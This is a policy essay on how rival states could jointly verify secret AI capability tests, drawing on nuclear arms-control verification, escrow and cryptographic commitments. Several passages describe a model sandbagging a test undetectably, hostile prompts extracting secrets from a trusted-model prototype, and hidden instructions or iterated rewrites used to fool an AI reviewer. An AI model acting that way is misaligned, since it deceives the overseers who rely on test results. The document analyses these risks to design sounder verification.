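The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on this problem from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the agency to verify plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons, even if the material's shape or composition was still secret. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) that they considered every available measurement method. All of the methods could have revealed weapon secrets to anyone who saw the raw data, so the parties settled on attribute checks behind an information barrier.

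The design favoured the host's security. The instruments had to be built in the country that would use them and certified by that country. A watchdog system would shut an instrument down if anyone opened it. This ruled out the IAEA's normal ways of authenticating equipment, and Shea called authentication the agency's "most challenging" task. One partial solution was to supply plutonium samples that should pass every check and others that should fail, so that inspectors could see whether the instrument responded correctly.

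B could run a similar check by testing a dummy program in the enclave, one built to get exactly 70 of the 100 answers right. A result of 41 would reveal a fault in the grading. A result of 70 would be less conclusive, because rigged software might recognise the dummy and grade it correctly. The plutonium samples leave the same doubt, because an instrument could be rigged to recognise them.

According to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, published by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, new administrations in the United States and Russia had decided to end the project by the time of the IAEA's 2002 conference. The parties had produced a model agreement but never put it into force. Scientists continued the work and in 2009 demonstrated a prototype that measured plutonium's neutrons and gamma rays behind an information barrier.

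The United Kingdom and Norway started a smaller project in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the partners had to avoid exchanging any information that could help it build one. They designed an information barrier together, and each country built a prototype of it in 2009, according to a presentation by the UK government (2012). The instrument uses gamma rays to check whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeds a threshold, without revealing the ratio. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the team tested the instrument on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, then improved the analysis and tested it on standard samples in 2014.

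The engineers bought ordinary commercial electronics and wrote the software twice to find out which version was easier to authenticate. One was in a high-level programming language, which people can read easily but a compiler must translate for the machine. The other was in assembly code, which is harder to read but closer to what the machine executes. Authentication would be much harder for A and B, because their trusted software would include graphics drivers, a model server and a grading program.

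The partners' inspection exercises also taught them that inspectors need more than a good instrument. In December 2010, Norwegians played inspectors under a fictional treaty at the UK's Atomic Weapons Establishment. Their hosts wouldn't explain how the warhead containers were built or provide plans of the building, so the inspectors couldn't tell whether the seals and the radiation detector would work properly or how the host might fool the detector, and they never developed a suitable inspection strategy. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that states should design equipment jointly for a particular treaty and agree in advance on what data it will collect and how it will analyse them.

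They also distinguish trust in the other side's intentions from confidence in one's own ability to detect cheating. Friendly inspectors and hosts may come to mistake trust for confidence. Google's pilot with AVERI may carry this risk, since the participants had good reasons to trust one another that A and B would not have.

Another approach is to use equipment too old to contain a relevant back door. Glaser's *Hardware Security at the Limit* (2018) describes a radiation detector that uses the 6502, a processor from the 1970s, and stores sensitive data on punched cards. The chip was designed for early home computers, so its designers would not have planned a back door for warhead inspections. A frontier model can't run on such a chip, but simple modern processors might be able to check parts of a test, as in Cankaya's work on recomputation.

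A and B's test is also harder than a warhead inspection because the measuring instrument, B's set of tasks, is secret too. In a warhead inspection, only the host has a secret object, and everyone is allowed to know how the neutron beam works. In the AI test, A hides the model and B hides the tasks, so each state is both a host and an inspector, and each has to certify and authenticate the same machine.

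### The 150-kiloton limit and the disputed conversion

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground with yields above 150 kilotons. A kiloton is the energy released by a thousand tonnes of TNT. The limit came from bargaining and was not dictated by physics, just as A and B's trigger of 60 is not dictated by biology. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) relays an account by William Hyland, a former deputy to Henry Kissinger. In his account, the US military wanted 600 kilotons, which Kissinger thought too high, and he and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed on 200. Kissinger then decided that 200 was still a bit too high, and President Nixon proposed 150 at the summit in Moscow.

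The two sides could at least say precisely what they were limiting. To estimate the yield from abroad, seismologists measured the magnitude of the resulting tremor. They used mainly the body-wave magnitude, m<sub>b</sub>, which comes from P waves, the compression waves that travel through the Earth's interior. Over the range of interest, it rises roughly with the logarithm of the yield Y in kilotons:

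- m<sub>b</sub> = a + b log₁₀ Y
- Y = 10<sup>(m<sub>b</sub> − a)/b</sup>

The constants a and b come from explosions of known yield. American scientists knew the yields of tests in Nevada, but most of the Soviet tests that seemed to exceed 150 kilotons took place in eastern Kazakhstan. The hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of a P wave's energy than the older, colder rock under the Kazakh site. An explosion of the same yield therefore produces a larger m<sub>b</sub> in Kazakhstan, and the formula based on Nevada tests overestimates its yield.

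Seismologists corrected for this by subtracting a bias from the magnitude before converting it. The correction matters a great deal because the scale is logarithmic. Take a slope of b = 0.75, a realistic value, and a reading that corresponds to 300 kilotons under the Nevada formula:

| Assumed bias | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 kilotons |
| 0.1 | About 221 kilotons |
| 0.2 | About 162 kilotons |
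| 0.3 | About 119 kilotons |

People could agree on the seismograph reading and still disagree on whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Some American critics thought the correction was politically convenient. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, which opposed the treaty, complained that the Carter administration had turned apparent 300-kiloton violations into compliant tests by introducing the correction in 1977. It added that Soviet tests soon seemed to be about twice the limit again.

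The seismological evidence for a bias was strong, however. Researchers used surface waves, which travel along the Earth's outer layers, to estimate separately the yields of Soviet tests between 1976 and 1982. They selected explosions that had released little natural stress in the rock, because that release can distort surface waves. The results confirmed a large difference between Nevada and Central Asia. The seven largest explosions had almost identical yields, close to 150 kilotons, as one would expect if the Soviet Union was testing right up to the limit.

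van der Vink and Paine, in their history of the renegotiation of the treaty's verification rules, argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainty in American monitoring and then treated it as a fatal flaw. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment asked a more useful question in OTA's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, namely down to what yield the United States could verify compliance with a test ban. A yes-or-no question about whether a treaty is verifiable invites each side to choose its own standard of proof.

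Governments argued over such standards in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to support a complete nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Daley treats both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and expects the same kind of dispute over limits on AI. Negotiators of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as a violation. A and B could adopt a similar rule for scores just above 60, although, unlike an explosion, a model would still exist after the breach.

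### The Joint Verification Experiment

The treaty's original protocol partly addressed the calibration problem by requiring each side to hand over the yields of two past explosions from each geologically distinct testing area, but only when the treaty was ratified. The United States delayed ratifying for years, partly because it doubted the treaty could be verified, so it didn't receive the information that could have reduced those doubts. A and B would do better to exchange calibration data before their legislatures vote.

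In 1988 the two governments tried measuring each other's explosions at close range. The Joint Verification Experiment consisted of an American test in Nevada on 17 August and a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September, with scientists from the other country present at each. A cable was placed in the ground near the explosive. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the scientists calculated the yield from how fast the cable shortened. This hydrodynamic method measures the shock wave close to the explosion, so P-wave absorption thousands of kilometres away doesn't affect it.

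Seismologists could then compare the yield with the seismic magnitude of the same explosion. If the yield is 120 kilotons and b is 0.75, for example, a magnitude of 6.0 gives a = 6.0 − 0.75 × log₁₀ 120, or about 4.44. They could use that value of a to reinterpret readings from other explosions at the site. But one explosion can't determine both a and b, or show how much the relation varies between places.

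Local geology continued to affect yield estimates. Ringdal (1989) compared recordings from a Norwegian seismic array with Soviet yield estimates and found that the relation of m<sub>b</sub> to yield differed between the north-eastern and south-western parts of a single test site. Another type of wave, Lg, which travels through the Earth's crust, showed promise for estimating yield very accurately where the signal was strong enough. With more than one kind of wave, seismologists could check whether an odd result came from the explosion or from the path to the instrument.

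The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment's success with leading to the treaty's ratification in December 1990. The new verification rules provided for hydrodynamic measurements and for seismic monitoring of any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. By then the Soviet Union had almost stopped testing, so there was little chance to see how well the improved system worked.

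A and B have the same kind of conversion problem. Their enclave might correctly report a score of 41, but B also needs to know how much a model with that score helps a novice. A conversion based on American models might be wrong for Chinese ones, for example because the tasks are in English or because one country's models explain their answers better to beginners. The nearest equivalent to the 1988 experiment would be for each state to host a human laboratory trial of a reference model, with the other's scientists watching, and compare the outcome with the model's score on the quick test.

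### Where the comparison with explosive yield fails

Yield is an amount of energy, so if the cable measures 120 kilotons and the seismograph 240, at least one of them is wrong, and better instruments should eventually agree. A model's capability, however, depends on the circumstances. The written virology test and the laboratory trial supported opposite conclusions about the models of 2025, but both results can be right because they concern different users doing different things.

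An explosion's yield also stays the same after the test, so scientists who improved the formula in 1988 could go back to a recording from 1976 and get a better estimate. By contrast, GPT-4 Turbo's score at exploiting software flaws rose steeply once researchers gave it better tools. The first score fairly measured what the model could do with the original tools, but it did not show what the same weights could do a few months later. The rock under Kazakhstan changes too slowly to spoil a calibration, but a new prompting method can make a calibration for AI models obsolete within weeks.

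Seismic waves cross borders whether or not a government cooperates, so Norwegian instruments could record Soviet explosions. A capability test sends out no comparable signal, so B depends on A for access to the model and cannot check the result with remote instruments of its own.

A bomb also cannot detect a seismograph and reduce its yield in response. A government can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method discussed in the debates over a complete test ban, but digging the cavity may leave other evidence. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, can produce a false result within the approved test without any outward sign.

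A and B could avoid the dispute about conversion by defining the trigger as a score of 60 under one fixed procedure, without claiming that 60 corresponds to a particular level of danger. Compliance would then be as clear as under a yield limit with a known conversion. But each time someone found a better way to use the models, the two states would have to decide whether the same score still justified letting training continue.

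## How rivals could approve a test they cannot fully read

Even with a fixed procedure, A must decide whether to approve tasks that B wrote and won't let A see. Those tasks will determine whether A must stop training, so A needs some reason to believe that they are relevant and that the answer key is right. B faces the same decision about any test that A writes for B's models.

No single measure would give A enough reason, but six partial ones could form a procedure:

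| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on the rules openly | Threat model, scoring rule, error rates, threshold | A shared document that leaves only the tasks hidden | Published proposals and joint tests by partner states |
| Let cleared experts read the tasks | Every task, in a secured site | Agreed yes-or-no findings | Adapted from published proposals |
| Open a random sample | 30 of 200 tasks | Those 30 tasks in full | Suggested here |
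| Calibrate on known models | Models that both states have studied | One score per model | Suggested here |
| Run two tests | One sealed test from each state | Two results and a rule for combining them | Private national tests are a published proposal; the rules are suggested here |
| Use an AI reviewer | The tasks and a list of permitted findings | Only those findings | Published proposals, with a prototype built for other uses |

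The suggestions made here rely on ordinary statistics, and the numbers in the examples are invented.

### Agree openly on everything except the tasks

A and B can start with the parts of the specification that are safe to share, including the scoring rule, the threshold, an outline of the threat model and the error rates both will tolerate. They might require the test to catch at least 80% of capable models and wrongly flag at most 5% of harmless ones. Nobody can look up these rates for a new test, but stated targets provide something to check in the later steps.

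Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, recommend a similar division for AI tests in general. They want designers to build the testing infrastructure in the open, perhaps with rewards for outsiders who find faults, but they would keep at least some of the test data private.

An open blueprint would tell A more about the hidden part. Suppose the threat model divides a novice's work into ten stages and the agreement calls for 20 tasks on each. B writes the 200 tasks in secret and gives each one a public label with its stage, the skill it tests and why B included it. The official test needs only 100 tasks, so the enclave can draw a new random set for each run. A learns roughly what B thinks is important, and B learns which parts of the outline A disputes.

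This step fails if the labels are vague or false. "Diagnose a failed cell culture" could describe a problem too hard for most graduate students or one that any chatbot can solve. A state could also slant the rules. Bucknall and colleagues point out that states and companies tend to use international standard-setting to advance their own interests, but add that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

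Misunderstandings may cause as much trouble as bad faith. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a case study of design work at OpenMined, draws on interviews and workshops from 2021 to 2023 with AI companies, non-profits, policy advisers and academics. Even when the enclave's protections worked, collaborations struggled with burdensome governance, unclear enforcement of policies and security guarantees that were hard to interpret. The prototypes in the study therefore included a shared project page that stated the purpose of the work. Evaluators could try their code on mock data first, and the parties whose data it affected could vote on whether to run it.

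A and B could do something similar with a mock test that follows the same blueprint but uses harmless tasks. If A's experts can't tell from the mock test what a label means, the two states can fix the wording before either reveals anything secret.

### Let a few cleared experts read the tasks

Someone A trusts has to check the tasks against their labels. Harack and colleagues describe a data centre where this could happen. A neutral state or an international institution would run it, and both rivals would verify and monitor it. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. Each rival might also reserve the right to wipe or destroy the machines' memory. Harack and colleagues think construction could plausibly start immediately, although some security problems have no publicly known robust solution.

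Harack and colleagues want human assessors mainly to examine the tested state's models, data and plans, but add that assessors from neutral states might also be allowed to see private tests. The tested state would have to agree to what an assessor may see. The assessor would then send both sides one bit, a yes or a no, for each judgement. How to send it is unresolved, but Harack and colleagues mention flags that observers could watch from far outside the building.

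For A and B, the panel might consist of two experts from each state and one from a neutral country. The states would agree in advance on the questions the panel must answer, such as whether at least 95% of the answers in the key are correct and whether every task matches its label. Both states would then learn the panel's answers and, officially, nothing else. Harack and colleagues doubt that people can add much to what software finds in something as enormous as a finished model, but they think people can make sense of smaller objects. A set of 200 tasks is small enough for experts to read in full.

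Enough yes-or-no answers can leak a lot of information. An expert who gave a separate verdict on each of the 200 tasks could encode a message of about 40 letters in the pattern of yeses and noes. The panel should therefore report only a few totals, and B's own experts on the panel could correct the faulty tasks before leaving the site.

What the assessors remember is a harder problem because, as Harack and colleagues point out, operators can't verifiably erase a person's memory as they can a computer's. They suggest banning assessors from working for any state or major AI company for some years. At the extreme, assessors might live and work at isolated sites for years, but Harack and colleagues consider this unworkable in most cases. Assessors could also handle the most sensitive material early in their term and less sensitive material later.

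Such a ban would be a particular problem here because many of the people who can judge an answer key about biological weapons already work for governments, and few of them would give up their careers to read one test. Microsoft and Huawei set milder precedents by letting governments examine sensitive source code in tightly controlled rooms. But those companies want to sell to the countries doing the examining, and remembering some of the code doesn't teach an inspector how to make a weapon.

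### Open a random sample

A panel that has to read 200 tasks can't spend a month on each. If A could take a few tasks home, its scientists could check the answers thoroughly, in a laboratory if necessary. A shouldn't let B choose which tasks to open, because B would choose its best ones.

B therefore commits to every task separately before the selection. Each commitment includes a random number, so that A can't confirm a guess about a task's contents. Each state then seals another random number, and the two states reveal these numbers together and combine them to pick the tasks. B opens those tasks, and A checks them against the commitments. Harack and colleagues recommend a related method for sealed declarations about sensitive sites, in which parts are opened at random or at the rival's choice. They warn that a declaration might be a lie if nobody ever opens any of it.

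Suppose the pool has N tasks, of which b are bad, and A opens k. The chance that A finds at least one bad task is:

1 − C(N − b, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so the fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no bad task. If 20 of the 200 tasks are bad, opening 30 finds at least one of them about 97% of the time. A few bad tasks are much harder to find:

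| Bad tasks among 200 | Open 30 | Open 60 | Open 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 97% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 5 | 56% | 84% | 95% |
| 1 | 15% | 30% | 45% |

A therefore can't conclude from a clean sample of 30 that the whole test is sound. A can rule out 18 or more bad tasks with about 95% confidence, but 17 could remain, a tenth of the 170 unopened tasks. If B had made those 17 trivially easy, a model that deserved a score of 55 would score about 60, and A would have to halt. A and B could open more tasks or make the trigger less sensitive to a difference of a few points.

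The states also need to agree on what counts as a bad task. A wrong answer in the key is a fairly clear fault, but A might call any task irrelevant if its model did well on similar ones. The agreement could allow objections only for wrong answers, false labels and tasks that an old, weak model can solve. One confirmed fault might oblige B to replace that task and open ten more, while three might let A reject the whole pool.

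Opened tasks can't be used in the test, because A could train its model to fail them. B has to write replacements if the pool runs low. A will also learn something about how B writes tasks, which may help it guess what the hidden ones are like. If a task is too hazardous for A's ordinary scientists to see, B could open it only to the expert panel, but then A loses the chance to examine it at length.

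Inspecting a sample of the tasks cannot reveal a danger that none of them covers. If B overlooked a route to the weapon, A could open all 200 tasks and find nothing wrong. A also has little reason to point out a gap in a test of its own model, so B has to look for gaps itself or ask neutral experts to compare the blueprint with the threat model.

### Calibrate the test on models that both states know

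A can learn more about the hidden tasks by seeing how models it already understands score on them. Models whose weights anyone can download are a natural choice, because both states can study them at length. A and B would first measure these models by other means, preferably in trials with novices, and record how they expect the hidden test to rank them. The enclave would then run the test and release one score for each model.

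A test that produced random scores would rank five models in the expected order only once in 120 tries, so a correct ranking is unlikely to be luck. But a test of general knowledge might also rank them correctly, since models that are better at biology are usually better at most things. A and B should therefore include models that differ mainly in the relevant skill. They could give one copy of an open model extra training in ordinary virology and another copy extra training in law, keeping both inside the secured site. A useful test should give the two copies clearly different scores.

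Calibration also limits how easy B can make its tasks. Suppose both states accept that an old model gives novices no substantial help. If that model scores 65, something is wrong with the tasks, the grading or the threshold, and A can object without seeing any of the questions.

B might try to get round this by choosing tasks that the reference models happen to fail but that newer models can do easily. To make that harder, A could name some of the reference models only after B has committed to its tasks. B would want the same right when A writes the test, and each side should be able to veto models that the other may have trained for the purpose.

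The weak point is establishing the reference models' capabilities by other means. Both sides need independent evidence about these models, as they do about the first genuine warhead, and the large laboratory trial of 2025 did not measure each model separately. A's newest model will also usually be stronger than any reference model, so the states may find that the test works well for models scoring between 20 and 50 and still have to guess how well it works around 60.

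### Give each state its own test

A and B could avoid some of these arguments if each wrote its own test. Harack and colleagues think it makes sense for major states to hold tests that they never reveal to another state or the public. A treaty could run both states' tests on every model it covers, but it would need a rule for cases where the tests' results conflict.

Take tests with the target error rates from above, so that each catches 80% of capable models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are capable. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the results are:

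| Rule | Capable models missed (of 200) | Harmless models halted (of 800) |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 40 | 40 |
| Halt if either test triggers | 8 | 78 |
| Halt only if both trigger | 72 | 2 |

The "either" rule suits a state that mainly fears missing a dangerous model, and the "both" rule suits one that mainly fears halting unnecessarily. Each rule also gives one state a lot of power. B can halt A under the "either" rule by writing a very easy test, while A can protect its own model under the "both" rule by writing a test so hard that no model will ever trigger it.

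The "both" rule is a poor choice between rivals because it gives the tested state a veto. The "either" rule is better if calibration can rule out tests that are far too easy. Running both tests on both states' models also helps, because B would then be subject to its own test. This restrains B less if its models are well behind A's.

One compromise would be to halt training if both tests trigger and assess the model more fully if only one does. Of the 1,000 models, 130 would halt at once, 128 of them capable. Another 140, nearly half of them capable, would be assessed further. The remaining 730 would continue training, including 8 capable models that both tests missed. The fuller assessment could include fine-tuning, human trials or a visit to the secured site, all of which cost too much to use on every model. The treaty would have to say whether training continues during the assessment,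 because A would have a reason to prolong the assessment if training continues, and B would have one if it stops.

All these figures depend on the two tests' errors being independent. Harack and colleagues make the same assumption when they multiply the chances of evading two checks, 20% and 5%, to get 1%. But the two tests might miss the same models, for example because both states' test writers read the same literature or because nobody has found the prompt that draws out the skill. If both tests miss the same 20 of the 200 capable models for such a reason, the "either" rule misses about 22 capable models instead of 8. A and B can reduce this risk by using different kinds of task, with one state testing written advice and the other testing how well a model helps a person in a simulated laboratory.

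### An AI reviewer that reports only agreed findings

An AI model could read every task and, unlike a human inspector, would not need other work afterwards. Scher and Thiergart suggest that rivals who distrust each other's inspectors might jointly build an "evaluations bot", which would work with sensitive data and release only a harmless final result. They rate the idea as moderately feasible and estimate that it would take one to four years to develop.

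*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed version. The parties agree on a model, its prompt, and its permitted inputs and outputs. The model must keep no memory of what it has read, and the parties must be able to check where information can flow. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores customers' data unsafely, but the business doesn't want to show its code. An agreed model reads the code and can answer only yes or no.

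The reviewer could read B's tasks and report how many have a doubtful answer, how many have a label that doesn't fit, and how many have a subject outside the threat model. A and B would both learn these three numbers, and B could separately receive the list of suspect tasks because it already knows what they contain.

The guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography. Shumailov and colleagues call them heuristic, because nobody can prove that a model will interpret a prompt in ordinary language correctly. When they asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check solutions to a puzzle similar to map colouring, it recognised only 14% of the correct solutions, although 83% of the solutions it accepted were correct. That model is very old, and current ones are far more capable. Shumailov and colleagues also noticed that the model was better at writing a program to check the solutions than at checking them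 itself. A and B could likewise use ordinary code to count tasks and look for duplicates, and leave only the judgements to the AI.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, have since built a working prototype with three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, one party supplied a document containing secrets and others asked questions about it. Hostile prompts made the unprotected models repeat a secret in 57% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Training the models to resist such prompts reduced the rate to between 11% and 18%. Duddu and He then also added another model to check each answer and rewrite it if necessary, which reduced the rate to about 1%. The answers remained almost as accurate as those of the unprotected models.

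When Duddu and He also counted paraphrases and hints, between 1% and 3% of answers to the hostile prompts still leaked something. The true rate may be higher, because the judge that looked for these leaks was the same kind of model as the checker meant to stop them, so both may miss the same leaks. They also marked the secret details in advance, assumed that everyone trusted the chip makers, and left out attacks that read secrets from a machine's timing or power use. A 1% leak rate is high for an answer key about weapons, though a fixed list of findings would leak much less than free text.

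B could also attack the reviewer's judgement. B writes the text that the reviewer reads, so it could hide instructions in a task or phrase a bad task in a way that wins approval. Both states would want the reviewer to be a model with open weights, which they can inspect. But Shumailov and colleagues point out that attackers can practise against an open model on their own computers. B could rewrite a flawed task thousands of times until its private copy of the reviewer accepted it.

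A could measure how good the reviewer is by slipping 20 deliberately faulty tasks into the pool. If the reviewer finds 18, it probably catches most careless mistakes, but this is little evidence that it would catch faults B has designed to escape it. Harack and colleagues suggest that many parties develop private checking tools, compare the results, and look more closely where they disagree. A and B could each bring their own reviewer and send disputed tasks to the human panel. This would save the experts time while leaving the final decision on those tasks to them.

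### What the leader and the follower each want

The states would also be bargaining over who has to stop first. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China and argues that the incentives of states entering an agreement may be sensitive to such a gap.

Suppose A leads by seven months and both states' models gain three points a month on the test. A's best model scores 41 and B's scores 20. A trigger of 50 stops A in three months, and B reaches the same score seven months later. A trigger of 80 stops A in 13 months. A loses its lead in both cases, but keeps it ten months longer with the higher trigger. A is therefore likely to argue for a high trigger and difficult tasks, while B will prefer a trigger that is low but still comfortably above its own models' scores.

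These positions could reverse if the treaty froze both states' training as soon as either reached the trigger. A would keep its lead during the freeze, so it might accept a low threshold, while B might want a higher one to have time to catch up. A leading state that fears its next model could cause a catastrophe may also want a low threshold, whatever its rival does.

A and B could make the bargaining less self-interested by fixing the threshold before either has run the test on its current models. Each would still know roughly where it stood from public benchmarks, but neither could calculate exactly which threshold suited it. They could also agree on how much help to a novice is too much, and use calibration to find the matching score. They would then be arguing about the calibration, for which there is at least some evidence.

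A state can pursue the same interests through the tasks. When B tests A's model, B gains if the tasks are too easy and A gains if they are too hard. B might also use its tasks to spy. Harack and colleagues give the example of a test that checks whether a rival's model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, which could reveal a weakness in the rival's military. Restricting the test code to an allowlist wouldn't prevent this, because the secret would leave the enclave as part of the score.

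For example, B could write 99 tasks that A's model is certain to get right and one that asks about camouflage. A score of 100 rather than 99 would then mean that the model recognised the pattern. Random opening would expose this trick, because almost every opened task would be far too easy. If B instead hid a single probe in an honest test, A would probably not find it, but B would learn very little from it, because the total score doesn't show which tasks the model got right. The danger is greater if A and B release scores for each stage separately or run the test on many versions of the same model.

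Harack and colleagues offer several partial defences but don't claim to have solved the problem. Each side could declare precisely what its test is for and how it works. The verifiers could then replace some of the hidden data with openly developed data of the declared kind and see whether the test still behaves as described. The rival could also keep its checks secret until the test's author has committed to the test's contents. An author who then refused a clearly harmless check would look guilty. Each surprise check works only once, since the author can prepare for it next time.

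### Joint testing by national institutes

Partner states have practised the open part of this procedure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science held joint testing exercises in November 2024 and February 2025 and published the results of a third in July 2025. Its guidance on automated tests came out in July 2026.

The February exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, with institutes and government offices from Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea. The language of the tasks would matter to A and B too.

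The exercise published in July tested AI agents, which can plan, use tools and carry out tasks. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) explains that it covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The members divided the work, and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Office was one of three that ran the cybersecurity tests. AISI says the aim was to build common best practices for testing agents. Sharing software seems to help, since Bucknall and colleagues report that the network used testing platforms from the United Kingdom and Singapore in a pilot exercise.

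These exercises are decent evidence that institutes from about ten jurisdictions can agree on how to run and interpret a test, but weak evidence that rivals could. China is not on AISI's list of the network's members, and the exercises aimed to improve methods, not to approve a test that some participants couldn't read. No participant would have had to halt its own training if a model scored too high, so none had much reason to push for a threshold that suited it.

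Even partners pursue their national interests. In February 2026, NIST (2026) reported that network members had reached a preliminary consensus on automated testing that reflected many of the US centre's efforts, and that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. This is normal diplomacy, but A and B should expect much harder bargaining over a rule that can stop one of them.

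Partners can lose access to models too. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays reports that the two companies would not give AISI their new models to test, and describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. If an allied government's institute can't count on access to the next model, B would need the treaty to guarantee its access.

Rivals have at least described the dangers together. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a 2024 review of the evidence cited by Bucknall and colleagues, had contributors from 30 countries, including the United States and China. Summarising published research is much easier than agreeing on a trigger, but it resembles the work A and B would need to do on their threat model.

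The two states could try the remaining steps on a harmless subject before using them on weapons. B could write 200 sealed tasks about brewing beer, deliberately include some wrong answers and easy questions, and record a list of these faults with a neutral institute. A would use the panel, the random sample, the reference models and the AI reviewer to look for the faults. The institute would then reveal the list, and both states could see how many faults each method had missed.

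## Escrow, revision and disputed results

Once A has approved B's sealed test, the two states need an escrow, meaning custody of the locked test under rules on who can open, run or change it. If B keeps the file, A will worry that B might change the tasks or refuse to produce them when A contests a result. A can't keep it either, because A could train its model to fail the tasks.

### Sealing the file and splitting the key

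A computer at the secured site where experts read the 200 tasks can also seal them by encrypting the file with a random key and publishing a commitment to its contents. A, B and a neutral institute each take a copy of the encrypted file. The computer then divides the key among them and deletes its own copy of the key. A can then be sure that others can open the approved file even if B refuses. The escrow doesn't keep the tasks secret from B, because B's scientists still know what they wrote.

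The usual way to divide a key is a method Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is 20 and any two of the three holders should be able to recover it. The computer picks a random number, say 7, and uses the line y = 20 + 7x. It gives A the line's height at x = 1, which is 27. B gets the height at x = 2, 34, and the institute gets the height at x = 3, 41. If A and the institute combine their shares, they find a slope of (41 − 27)/2 = 7 and can follow the line back to 20 at x = 0. A alone has one point, and a line through one point can have any height at x = 0. Real systems use very large numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock, so the size of a share gives no hint of the key. To require three holders, the computer would use a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

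| Rule | Who can open the file | Who can block opening | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three holders | Only all three together | Any one of them | A veto, or a lost share |
| Any two of three | Any pair | Any pair | The institute colludes with one state |
| Institute alone | The institute | The institute | Bribery, theft or pressure on one office |

If any t of n holders can open the file, t of them can collude to open it and n − t + 1 can block it. Raising t makes collusion harder but blocking easier.

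Professional cryptographers have got this balance wrong. Schneier relays in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to void its 2025 election because counting the votes required all three trustees' keys, and one trustee had irretrievably lost his. The association reran the election under a rule requiring only two of the three keys. heise online's *WTF* comments that the cryptographers had evidently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. The danger is worse between rivals, because a state that expects a dispute to go against it could lose its share on purpose, and nobody could prove that the loss was deliberate.

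A and B could do better with five shares, any four of which would open the file. Each state would hold one, and three institutes in different neutral countries would hold the others. The file could then be opened even if one state refused or one share were lost. A could read B's test without B's consent only if all three institutes helped, and the institutes couldn't open it by themselves. The states could also set different rules for different actions, such as requiring three shares to run the test in an approved enclave, four to show tasks to experts, and both states' consent to change anything.

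### Declarations opened one site at a time

If a single key unlocks the whole file, the holders must open everything or nothing. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) addressed this problem for nuclear talks with North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of nuclear sites at the start, but North Korea could fear that the list would be used to choose targets if the talks collapsed. Under the proposal, North Korea would commit to the whole list at once and reveal it in steps.

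The design divides a map of North Korea into a grid of 151,200 points. For each point, North Korea writes a message that either describes a site or states that there is none, and hashes it together with random numbers. It then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this through 18 levels until a single hash remains. It publishes only this top hash, which is short enough for a diplomat to carry on a piece of paper. To reveal one site, North Korea shows the Americans the message and the few neighbouring hashes they need to recalculate the top one, without revealing anything about any other site.

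Each message also has an outer layer that gives the facility's type, location and status, along with a hash of an inner layer that lists warheads and nuclear material. North Korea could open the inner layer just before an inspection. If the Americans suspect an unlisted site, they name the coordinates, and North Korea must prove whether its declaration includes a site there. A listed site can be inspected later, but an unlisted one requires an immediate special inspection. North Korea therefore has a reason to make its declaration complete from the start.

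B has already committed to each task separately for the random sample. If it also layered each commitment, with the public label outermost, then the task, then the answer, it could reveal a disputed task's wording without revealing the answer. Philippe and colleagues also suggest that a state sign each periodic declaration together with a hash of the previous one. If B did this for each version of the test, it couldn't later deny what an earlier version contained.

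The comparison fails on completeness. Every place in North Korea has a point on the grid, so inspectors can check an empty entry by going there. Nobody can list every route to a biological weapon, so neither state can find gaps in the test this way. A test also has to be usable while it is sealed, whereas a site declaration isn't needed until someone opens it.

The escrow remains a proposal, though others have taken up the idea. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) describes how a state could use protected declarations to show that randomly chosen missile silos are empty. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) combine commitments with zero-knowledge proofs to track individual warheads.

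Seals can also weaken with age. Cryptographers have broken older hash functions by finding two different files with the same hash. Philippe and colleagues recommend combining several functions, perhaps one chosen by each side, and committing again if doubts arise. A new commitment would stop B from swapping tasks, but it can't protect an encrypted copy that somebody has already stolen and may be able to decrypt in twenty years.

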